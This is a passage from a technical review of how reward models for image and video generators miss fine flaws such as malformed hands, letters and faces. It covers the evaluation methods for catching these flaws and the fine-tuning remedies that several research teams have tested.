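The gold score fell when the generator learned to satisfy an object detector or a text reader, so it detected damage in those runs. But it rose by 16% in the PickScore run, even though Wang and colleagues found badly distorted body proportions as well as the nearly identical faces. Their modified training method preserved realistic bodies and reached a gold score of 1.20. The gold score ranked these two runs correctly, but a developer with only the PickScore run would have concluded that the images had improved.

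PickScore and HPSv2 use the same type of CLIP encoder, and ImageReward also shrinks images to 224 pixels, so all three could miss the same small flaws. The models' training on human preferences may explain more of this failure than lost pixels do, since distorted body proportions can be large enough to survive resizing and UnifiedReward is a vision-language model with a different encoder. All three metrics miss the nearly identical faces because they score one image at a time.

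Averaging doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that each of k metrics equals the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

When three metrics have errors with equal variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ = 0.8, their average has an error variance of 0.87σ², only 13% lower than that of a single metric. Averaging also can't reveal a flaw that none of the metrics responds to.

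The gold score's ratios also depend on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would leave all its predicted preferences unchanged, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. But in the PickScore run, adding 1 would reduce ImageReward's ratio from 1.32 to 1.17 and the gold score from 1.16 to 1.11.

*GRPO-Guard* used only PickScore to monitor image quality while training on the object and text rewards, according to its supplement. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for each of these two tasks, but they did not compare images from the PickScore runs, where the automatic metrics were least independent of the reward.

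Hong and colleagues found that tuning Janus-Pro-7B with Grounding DINO as the reward also raised its ORM score, which likewise depends on recognising objects. A useful held-out metric should therefore differ from the reward in input size, encoder and training labels. Developers should also test the metric on flawed images before relying on it.

### People who look closely

Human raters can notice flaws that every metric misses, but only if the display preserves them. A face 64 pixels wide in a 1024-pixel image shrinks to 25 pixels when the image appears in a 400-pixel column. Raters need to view the image at full size, zoom in on each region and answer a specific question, such as whether any face is malformed. If they are asked only which picture is better, they may notice a malformed face and still choose that picture for its lighting.

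In a test by Burgess and colleagues, ten people checked 600 generated images for deformed hands. By majority vote, they caught 62% of the hands that the datasets listed as flawed, and 81% of the images they flagged were on that list. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters was 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters often disagreed about small or blurry hands, crowded scenes and artistic styles. Raters in a study by Zhang and colleagues were nearly perfect, but the images in that study had obvious defects, and the answer options suggested where to look.

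Asking raters to mark the flawed region makes their judgements easier to check. For *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), 12 annotators outlined 18,202 flaws in images from 13 generators. Each annotator could see the earlier marks and add missing ones. This reduces the number of missed flaws, but the marks are no longer independent, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are accurate. In a smaller survey, reported in *AI-Generated Images* (2026), participants marked one or two suspicious points in each of 52 generated images and explained their choice. Because participants could mark only two points per image, the marks show what people notice most but can't be used to count every flaw.

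These projects followed a dataset of about 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images, described in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023). Three annotators marked flawed points in each image and rated its plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5. For about 85% of the images, the three annotators' ratings differed by at most one point. Each mark stands for a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. In a 1024-pixel image, the disc can contain a whole 64-pixel face, so the mark can identify the face but not a misshapen eye within it.

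The ratings also help to separate the causes of an unseen feature. The table shows how strongly several models' scores correlated with people's ratings.

| Model | Plausibility | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on the ratings | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the ratings | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Liang and colleagues' model | 0.69 | 0.47 |

PickScore's correlation with plausibility was almost zero, although only about 10% of the images in its source dataset were free of flaws. This may be partly because PickScore learned to compare images with the same prompt, whereas this test compares scores across prompts. But CLIP reached a correlation of 0.39 after training on the plausibility ratings, so a model of the same kind can learn something about these flaws if the labels reflect them.

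ResNet-50, an older and simpler network, did better than CLIP on plausibility but much worse on the match with the prompt. CLIP's training on captions may therefore be a poor starting point for detecting flaws. Liang and colleagues' model did best on both, but it had a different architecture, different pretraining, and training on the marked regions, so the comparison can't show how much the marks contributed.

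### Vision-language judges, with and without crops

A VLM judge can check far more images than people can, but the service that runs it may shrink large images first. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured the effect by asking seven models to read random five-character codes in images of different sizes. In an image 1024 pixels wide, no model needed letters taller than 6 pixels to read them at least half the time. In an image 8000 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 12 pixels high and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed about 13. Shrinking is therefore not the main obstacle for typical generated images, though it can matter for very large ones.

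Crops can help even when the judge receives every pixel. Vohra and Xu asked models 601 questions about small details in large photographs. Showing each photograph as an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. On photographs that Claude received at full size, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 for Sonnet 5.5.

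When the tiles revealed the right answer but the whole photograph did not, the Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer from the whole photograph 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% to 9% for the Claude models. An evaluator using Claude could therefore save money by adding tiles only when the model is unsure, but the same method would miss many of Gemini's errors.

Burgess and colleagues tested how well models detect deformed bodies in images. When simply asked to find artifacts, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 44% of the flawed images and had an F1 score of 0.56. With crops, separate checks for each type of error, examples and an optimised instruction, it caught 91% and its F1 score rose to 0.82. The same changes raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 0.22 to 0.80.

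In another of their tests, separate checks with crops raised GPT-4o's F1 score only from 0.17 to 0.27, but adding labelled examples raised it to 0.82. This suggests that a lack of pixels was not the model's main problem. The examples may have made it report flaws more readily. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 0.58 to 0.73 with the separate checks and crops alone.

Developers need to measure a judge's false alarms on generated images. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered "none of these" to all three questions about a defect's location and type for 96% of real photographs, but for less than 1% of generated pictures without the defect in question. Those pictures may have had other small flaws, but a developer who calibrated this judge on photographs could greatly underestimate its false alarms on the base model's images. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the image,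 Claude still chose an answer to the question about defect type 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 always reported that the image was missing. Developers can easily find judges that guess by including some questions without an image.

Separate questions also make a judge's verdict easier to interpret. In Kao and colleagues' chef's hat example, the generator tuned on HPSv3 did well on superficial visual quality but poorly on structure and the details of the prompt. A single overall question would be a weaker test. When Kao and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-32B which of two images was better, it agreed with people only 64% of the time on a recent benchmark.

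### Measuring texture directly

Blur, speckle and stripes change an image's frequency content, which a program can measure without a trained encoder. A Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns with different spacings. If F(k) is the strength of the pattern with frequency k, the share of fine detail above a cutoff f is

S = Σ_{|k|>f} |F(k)|² / Σ_{|k|>0} |F(k)|²

Blurring lowers S and speckle raises it, so a generator that smooths skin and adds speckle can leave S unchanged. The developer should therefore compare the whole spectrum with the base model's. Stripes appear in the spectrum as narrow peaks. Wang and colleagues found horizontal and vertical stripes in images from FLUX.1-dev after tuning with an older method. The gold score fell to 0.88 in the run with the object reward, but only to 0.96 in the run with the text reward. PickScore barely changed in the text reward run,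 from 21.6 to 21.5.

Frequency measures can't detect malformed shapes, because a sharply rendered hand with six fingers has much the same texture as a normal one. A soft background also lowers S even though it isn't a flaw, so the comparison works best between matching regions, such as skin with skin.

### How many images are enough

Suppose that the base model ruins 5% of faces and the tuned model 8%. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the increase, each model must produce about

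n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.05 · 0.95 + 0.08 · 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

images with one face each. If only three in ten images contain a face, that means about 3,500 images per model. With 100 faces from each model, the chance of detecting the increase is only about 14%. The audit of 205 failures of the tuned FLUX.2 was useful for finding recurring patterns, but a sample of that size would usually miss a change this small.

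Using the same prompts and seeds for both models can reduce the number of images needed. If 4% of all faces go from good to bad after tuning and 1% go from bad to good, about 430 matched pairs are enough to detect the change. Matching doesn't reduce the number if the two models' errors are unrelated.

An evaluator needs more images when raters are imperfect. If raters catch 62% of ruined faces and never flag a good one, the evaluator needs about 1,750 images per model. If they also flag 5% of good faces, the evaluator needs about 4,260.

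Averaging the ratings of whole images hides such a change even more. If a ruined face lowers an image's rating by one point, three more ruined faces per hundred images lower the average by 0.03. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, detecting that drop takes about 17,400 images per model. If better lighting also adds 0.1 to every rating, the average rises by 0.07 even though more faces are ruined. Evaluators should therefore report the rate of each serious flaw separately from overall quality.

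The degradation test, the encoder round trip and crop scoring can help identify why a reward model misses a flaw. The table shows when the other checks can still catch the damage.

| Check | The encoder lost the detail | The scoring head ignores it | The human comparisons never expressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation test | encoder output and score both stay flat | output changes but score stays flat | annotators under the original conditions show no preference |
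| Encoder round trip | decoded clean and flawed images look alike, unless the decoder is too weak | flaw reappears in decoded images but doesn't affect the score | no evidence |
| Crop scoring | only a crop from the original reveals the flaw | a crop from the resized image also reveals it | possible if even a large crop doesn't change the score |
| Same prompt and seed | works if raters view full-size images | works | works if raters answer a specific question |
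| Held-out metric | works only if its encoder keeps the detail | works if its score depends on the detail | works only if its training labels covered the flaw |
| Raters with zoom or region marks | works | works | works, and can supply the missing labels |
| VLM judge with crops | works if the crops come from the original | works if the judge reports flaws readily enough | works if the question names the flaw |
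| Frequency measures | works for blur, speckle and stripes | same | same |

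## Experiments that try to protect the missing detail

If a generator draws bad hands because its reward doesn't respond to them, adding a reward that does should improve the hands. Several teams have tried this with detectors for artifacts, malformed letters and bad faces. Others left the reward's input unchanged and either restrained the generator or kept retraining the reward.

When training with a detector improves the detail, it shows that the generator could draw the detail better once the reward depended on it. This is weaker evidence about why the old reward missed the detail, because a new detector usually brings a different encoder, a larger input and new labels all at once.

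### An artifact detector made from 200 images

To build ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues optimised an instruction for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200 labelled images. They started with a simple question asking whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts, which an automatic search then improved:

1. The model answers the current question for every labelled image, and the search collects the images where it gives the wrong answer more than half the probability.
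2. A language model looks at a sample of these mistakes, describes what went wrong and rewrites the question.
3. The search scores all old and new questions by how much probability the model now gives the right answers, and keeps the best few.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, the best question becomes the detector's instruction.

The reward comes from the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no":

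R = p_no / (p_yes + p_no)

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 0.25. Because the scale is continuous, making an artifact less obvious raises the generator's reward even if the answer is still "yes".

Hong and colleagues then repeated their Janus-Pro training runs with this score added to each reward. The table shows the 7B model's results without and with the detector. The AI judges were the same as before, and GPT-4o also rated aesthetics. The original model scored 0.547 for realism, 0.553 for aesthetics and 0.869 for faithfulness.

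| Reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 | 0.854 → 1.068 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 | 0.896 → 0.984 |
| ORM | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 | 0.861 → 0.925 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 | 0.896 → 0.984 |
| T2I-R1 mixture | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 | 0.906 → 0.964 |

The detector raised realism and faithfulness above the original model's levels in every run. (Two rows have the same faithfulness scores to four decimal places, so one may be a copying error.) In the HPSv2 run, tuning without the detector had lowered faithfulness by only 0.015, and adding the detector raised it by 0.214, so most of that gain was an improvement on the original model rather than a repair of damage from tuning. This fits the theory of ideal tuning, in which a feature the reward ignores stays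 roughly the same and a feature it includes improves.

Some of the gain in realism probably comes from better colour and lighting rather than better structure. The optimised instruction mentions irregular lighting, and Hong and colleagues credit the detector with reducing over-saturated colours as well as distortions. HPSv2 already detects colour but overvalues it, so this part of the gain comes from correcting that error. Reducing the saturation of images from the HPSv2-only run and rating them again would show how large this part is.

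The loss of aesthetic quality supports the same conclusion. It was largest in the three runs whose reward included HPSv2, small with ORM, and absent with Grounding DINO. If making objects well-formed lowered aesthetic quality by itself, the score should have fallen with Grounding DINO too. The detector seems to conflict mainly with the vivid look that HPSv2 encourages. Even after the drop, the HPSv2 run's aesthetic score was slightly above the original model's.

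These results don't show whether HPSv2's encoder lost the artifacts or its scoring head didn't use them. Repeating the training with every image shrunk to 224 pixels before ArtifactReward scores it would test how much the small input matters. If the gains remained, lost pixels could not be the main reason that HPSv2 misses artifacts. Having people count the malformed objects would also help, since all the published scores come from AI judges.

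### A reward for the shape of letters

Zhu and colleagues used their trained detector, TextPecker, as a reward for lettering. It transcribes the image and puts a special marker in place of each malformed character. The structure score is

S_Q = 1 − ω · N_a/N_P, with a minimum of 0

where N_P is the number of characters in the image and N_a is the number that the detector marks as malformed. They set ω to 5 during training, because strong generators make few errors and a simple proportion would hardly penalise them.

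The meaning score, S_E, compares words. An algorithm pairs the words in the image with the requested words so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Each pair costs its edit distance divided by the length of the longer word, and each unpaired word costs 1. Dividing the total cost by the larger of the two word counts and subtracting the result from 1 gives S_E. The full reward is

R = 0.5 · S_E + 0.5 · S_Q

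Suppose a poster should read OPEN DAILY, but part of the P's bowl is missing. A text recognition model that silently corrects the letter gives the poster full marks. TextPecker marks one of the nine letters as malformed, so S_Q = 1 − 5/9 = 0.44. The marked letter also counts as an error in OPEN, giving that word an error of 1/4, so S_E = 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. The reward is the average of the two scores, 0.66. With two malformed letters, S_Q is already zero, and further damage lowers the reward only through S_E.

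Zhu and colleagues changed one part of the reward at a time when they tuned FLUX.1-dev:

| Reward | Structure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| plain text reader, whole text compared at once | 0.976 | 0.602 |
| plain text reader, words paired | 0.976 | 0.644 |
| TextPecker, words paired | 0.984 | 0.702 |
| TextPecker, words paired, with structure score | 0.988 | 0.719 |

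Pairing the words improved meaning by 0.042 but did not improve structure. This would be expected if the plain reader's transcript contains no information about subtle malformations, since a better formula couldn't recover them. Replacing the reader improved both scores. In total, the share of flawed characters fell from 2.4% to 1.2%, a small absolute change but half of the errors that the plain reader had left. About a third of the gain in meaning came from the pairing formula, not from better perception of letter shapes.

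TextPecker also produced the grades in this comparison, so the benchmarks' own text metrics offer a partial check. FLUX scored 0.845 with the full reward and 0.754 with the plain reader on one benchmark, 0.811 and 0.736 on another, and the same with both on a third. These results support the claim that the words became more accurate, but the metrics use ordinary readers and can't confirm the improvement in letter shape.

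The two kinds of metric sometimes disagree. When Zhu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, replacing the plain reader's reward with theirs raised word accuracy on one benchmark from 0.513 to 0.596 but lowered TextPecker's own meaning score from 0.671 to 0.593. They argue that plain readers overestimate the quality of flawed text. That explanation is less convincing because the two models had almost the same structure score, 0.943 for one and 0.944 for the other.

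The letter-shape reward's advantage over a plain reader also varies with the generator and the training recipe. In a later version, Zhu and colleagues used a more stable training method and gave 30% of the reward's weight to PickScore and an aesthetic predictor. From the first recipe to the second, its lead in meaning, averaged over four English benchmarks, shrank from 0.045 to 0.030 for FLUX.1-dev but grew from 0.014 to 0.048 for Qwen-Image. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a deficit of 0.005 became a lead of 0.017. The published results for the second recipe include only text scores, so they don't show whether the two general rewards restored the attractiveness lost by training on text alone.

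### Tuning for better faces

Liao and colleagues used FaceScore, their metric for cropped faces, to tune SDXL. They generated 50 images for each of 400 prompts about people and ranked them by FaceScore. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the better image of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the base model.

On 1,000 new prompts, the average FaceScore rose from 2.21 to 4.08, while a version of SDXL with ordinary preference tuning reached 2.60. Five annotators also favoured faces from the FaceScore-tuned model over those from each of the other two models. This human comparison matters because FaceScore had served as the training signal. General quality, measured by ImageReward, rose from 0.77 to 0.91, less than the 1.03 reached with ordinary tuning.

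Ordinary preference tuning slightly raised SDXL's FaceScore, so these results show no sign that general preferences had damaged its faces. Adding a face-specific signal produced a much larger improvement.

The tuned model also drew larger, unobstructed faces that looked towards the viewer. Liao and colleagues consider this reasonable, since larger faces contain more detail. But the generator can also earn a higher score this way by avoiding small faces instead of learning to draw them. A prompt for a crowded market might then produce a portrait with a few stalls behind it. To test whether the tuned model draws faces better, evaluators could compare faces of the same size and angle in its images and the base model's.

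Face restoration, which turns a blurred or damaged photograph of a face into a clear one, provides a closer look at how a face reward fails. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionReward*, retrained part of HPSv2 on 117,540 pairs of face images. The pairs came from 19,590 photographs, each with three restored versions of a degraded copy. The original always counted as better than a restoration. Annotators labelled some of the pairs of restorations, and a small classifier labelled the rest from six standard quality metrics.

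On 360 pairs of faces, HPSv2 matched people's judgments 63.1% of the time and the retrained model 87.8%. Both models have the same architecture, so HPSv2's main weakness on large faces seems to be a lack of suitable training comparisons. The faces in this test filled most of the picture, so small background faces remain a separate problem. The retraining changed the last 20 layers of the image encoder, so it can't show whether the detail had previously been lost in those layers or was present but unused.

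Wu and colleagues used this reward to tune DiffBIR, a restoration model based on Stable Diffusion. They added terms that kept the result similar to the original photograph and the weights close to their starting values. With the reward fixed, the restored faces developed acne-like marks. A plausible reason is that the reward had learned to associate skin texture with real photographs and did not distinguish healthy texture from blemishes.

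They fixed this by updating the reward during training. At regular intervals, the current restoration model produces new faces, and the reward model learns to score the original photograph s above the restored version ŝ by minimising

−log [e^s / (e^s + e^ŝ)]

The marks disappeared from the sample pictures. MUSIQ, an automatic measure of image quality, rose from 71.1 with the fixed reward to 74.8 with the updated one. The untuned model had scored 74.5, so overall quality was about the same as before tuning, while a measure of how well the face kept its identity had improved.

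The reward model could learn to penalise the acne marks, so its input still contained the necessary information. The acne is therefore an example of a feature that the reward model detected but scored wrongly. The remedy is also unusually easy to apply in restoration, because every output can be compared with a correct answer. A text-to-image generator has no original photograph to use for this comparison.

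### Keeping the generator close to its base model

In the ideal case, tuning with a KL penalty does not change how common images with the same encoder output are relative to each other, although the penalty adds no information about hands or letters to the reward.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, tested the penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With their choice of sampling noise, the penalty at noise level t simplifies to

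(Δt/2) · (a/2 + 1/a)² · ((1 − t)/t) · ‖v − v₀‖²

where v and v₀ are the velocities predicted by the tuned and base models, Δt is the step size and a sets the amount of random noise. The level t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. The factor (1 − t)/t is 1/9 at t = 0.9 and 9 at t = 0.1, so the same difference in velocity costs 81 times as much near the end. The late steps refine fine detail, which means that this penalty protects detail more strongly than composition. Zhu and colleagues' later recipe used ‖v − v₀‖² alone, which weighs all noise levels equally.

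One penalised run raised GenEval accuracy to 95%, and another raised text accuracy from 59% to 92%. Liu and colleagues also scored images for DrawBench, a set of varied prompts, with the Aesthetic Score, DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, and all four stayed about the same in the GenEval run. Penalised runs could reach the same reward as runs without a penalty but took longer, so the penalty did more than stop training early.

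*dFlowGRPO* (2026) makes a similar comparison for discrete flow models, a related type of generator. Runs with and without the penalty followed nearly the same path, and both reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps. On DrawBench, the model trained with the penalty scored clearly higher on most of the other rewards. This agrees with the theory that, among distributions with equal reward, the penalty favours the one closest to the base model.

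Liu and colleagues' preference experiment used PickScore as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the images lost their variety, but the automatic measures of image quality did not fall. Neither PickScore nor those measures can detect a loss of variety, because they score one image at a time.

The evidence that small details are protected is weaker, because a whole-image score can stay flat while background faces get worse, and several of these metrics shrink the image before scoring it. The protection may also depend on the settings. The ImageReward score fell in Wang and colleagues' run with the same generator, method and object reward. A difference in penalty strength might explain this.

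Even a perfect penalty could only preserve what the base model does. If the base model ruins one hand in ten, the penalty would not lower that rate.

### Borrowing detail from the original generator

*Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents R0, also called Reward-Instruct, which trains a generator to produce an image in four steps by maximising several rewards at once. The reward models were mostly trained on images of about 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the generator produces images of 1024 by 1024. Luo and colleagues expected fine detail to suffer, so they added a guide that works at full resolution.

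The guide estimates whether a noisy image x looks like a version of a high-resolution picture. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log p(high | x) = ∇ log p(x | high) − ∇ log p(x | low)

The first term on the right comes from the original generator, which already models high-resolution images. The second comes from a copy fine-tuned on low-resolution images. The two contributions cancel where the networks make the same prediction, for instance about where a person stands. The remaining gradient points towards features that distinguish sharp pictures from coarse ones.

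The guide can therefore push the generator towards details that the reward's gradient can't reach, by the chain rule. In the published example, images made from the same starting noise look much clearer with the guide than without it. But Luo and colleagues report no measurements that isolate the guide's effect. With Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, their complete method raised HPSv2.1 from 31.4 to 34.0, and FID worsened from 28.7 to 32.0.

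A sharp image can still contain a hand with six fingers. The guide helps with form, such as the shape of a hand, only to the extent that the original generator and its low-resolution copy differ on it. The guide also rewards images that are unlikely under the low-resolution copy, which could in principle lead to over-sharpened textures that are also unlikely in real photographs.

Luo and colleagues found that the guide was not enough on its own, so their training also penalises the squared distance between the generator's current and original weights. Without this penalty, the images deteriorated badly even when training maximised several rewards together. Combining rewards helped because images that exploit one reward may score poorly on another, but this works only where the rewards have different weaknesses.

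*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) smooths the reward instead. It perturbs both the image and the reward model's weights, then follows the gradient of the flatter reward this produces. In its example, ordinary tuning raises HPSv2.1 while other metrics fall, and tuning with the flatter reward improves all of them. This works well against narrow peaks, where a tiny change to an image produces an undeserved high score. It can't restore detail that the encoder discards, because every perturbed copy of the image passes through an encoder with the same limited input.

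### Refitting the reward to new images

Su and colleagues designed CORE to counter distributional escape. It keeps refitting their latent reward model to the video generator's latest output.

In each round, they first freeze the generator and update the scoring head ten times. Each update uses a newly generated video, a preferred real video and a real video with a known weakness, such as a lack of motion. If ℓ is the head's raw score, the loss is

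log(1 + e^(ℓ(generated) − ℓ(preferred))) + 0.5 · log(1 + e^(ℓ(weak) − ℓ(preferred)))

The first term trains the head to score the generator's current output below good real videos. With this term alone, the head could learn to detect faint traces of the generator that viewers never notice. The second term trains the head to distinguish good real videos from bad real videos.

They then freeze the head and update the generator once. The reward term pushes the generator's score up only until it matches the score of the real video for the same prompt, so scoring higher brings no further reward. The term was zero in 44% of the generator's updates. Two further terms keep the generated videos' features close to those of real videos and preserve the original training objective.

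| Method | Imaging quality | Motion | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| original generator | 67.9 | 68.1 | 81.4 |
| fixed reward, step 500 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| refitting without the new constraints, step 300 | 63.8 | 89.7 | 83.6 |
| the same run, step 750 | 62.1 | 19.4 | 73.4 |
| CORE, step 600 | 64.4 | 86.7 | 84.1 |

Refitting alone delayed the failure but did not prevent it. By step 750 the videos were nearly static, which raised their frame-to-frame consistency scores. CORE remained stable at step 600, and its generated videos no longer scored higher than real ones. New training examples and a limit on the target score removed the collapse without giving the encoder any more detail, which supports the escape explanation.

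Imaging quality, the measure closest to fine detail, remained below the original generator's in every version. The head barely distinguished real videos from generated ones, giving both an average score of about 0.55. If the generated videos had visibly less detail than the real ones, the similar scores would suggest that the head can't detect the missing detail from the encoder's output, even after repeated training on that output. But Su and colleagues offer another explanation. The real training videos were only 480p, and the generator may have learned to imitate their appearance. Measuring the imaging quality of the real videos would help decide between the two explanations.

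The size of CORE's overall benefit is uncertain. Two runs reported in an appendix, with the same full objective and also at step 600, averaged 81.0 and 81.4 across the six measures, no better than the original generator. Their imaging quality was 61.2 and 61.5.

### Flaws without a detector

A detector protects only against the flaws it recognises. Ban and colleagues built theirs for failures they had already observed, such as garbled text that nobody requested. Hong and colleagues' instruction covers a wider range of flaws, but it depends on which artifacts appeared in about 200 images and on what Qwen2.5-VL-7B can perceive.

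Suppose a base model ruins 10 of every 100 faces and a detector recognises 8 of them. If tuning eliminates those 8 and leaves the other images in their old proportions, 2 of the remaining 92 faces (2.2%) are still ruined, but the detector finds none. If drift in the weights then doubles the number of flaws the detector misses, neither the reward nor the detector's count will change. A second detector built on the same model, as in Ban and colleagues' study, may not help because it could share the first one's weaknesses.

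An added detector is itself a learned reward, so optimisation can exploit it. The acne-like marks appeared under a reward built specifically for faces. Liao and colleagues had a similar problem when they used FaceScore's gradient to steer SDXL during denoising, without changing SDXL's weights. The gradient sometimes became so large that it left stripes in the image, so they had to cap it. A veto reduces this risk because passing it adds nothing to an image's reward, but flaws that the check misses can still raise that reward.

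Some detectors also penalise details that people want. TextPecker is less accurate on artistic lettering, and its synthetic training errors are made from stroke data that exist only for standard fonts. A generator tuned on this reward might therefore produce cleaner text on signs but plainer lettering on posters. Its benchmark scores would still improve, because the benchmarks count malformed characters and don't measure whether an unusual stroke was intentional.
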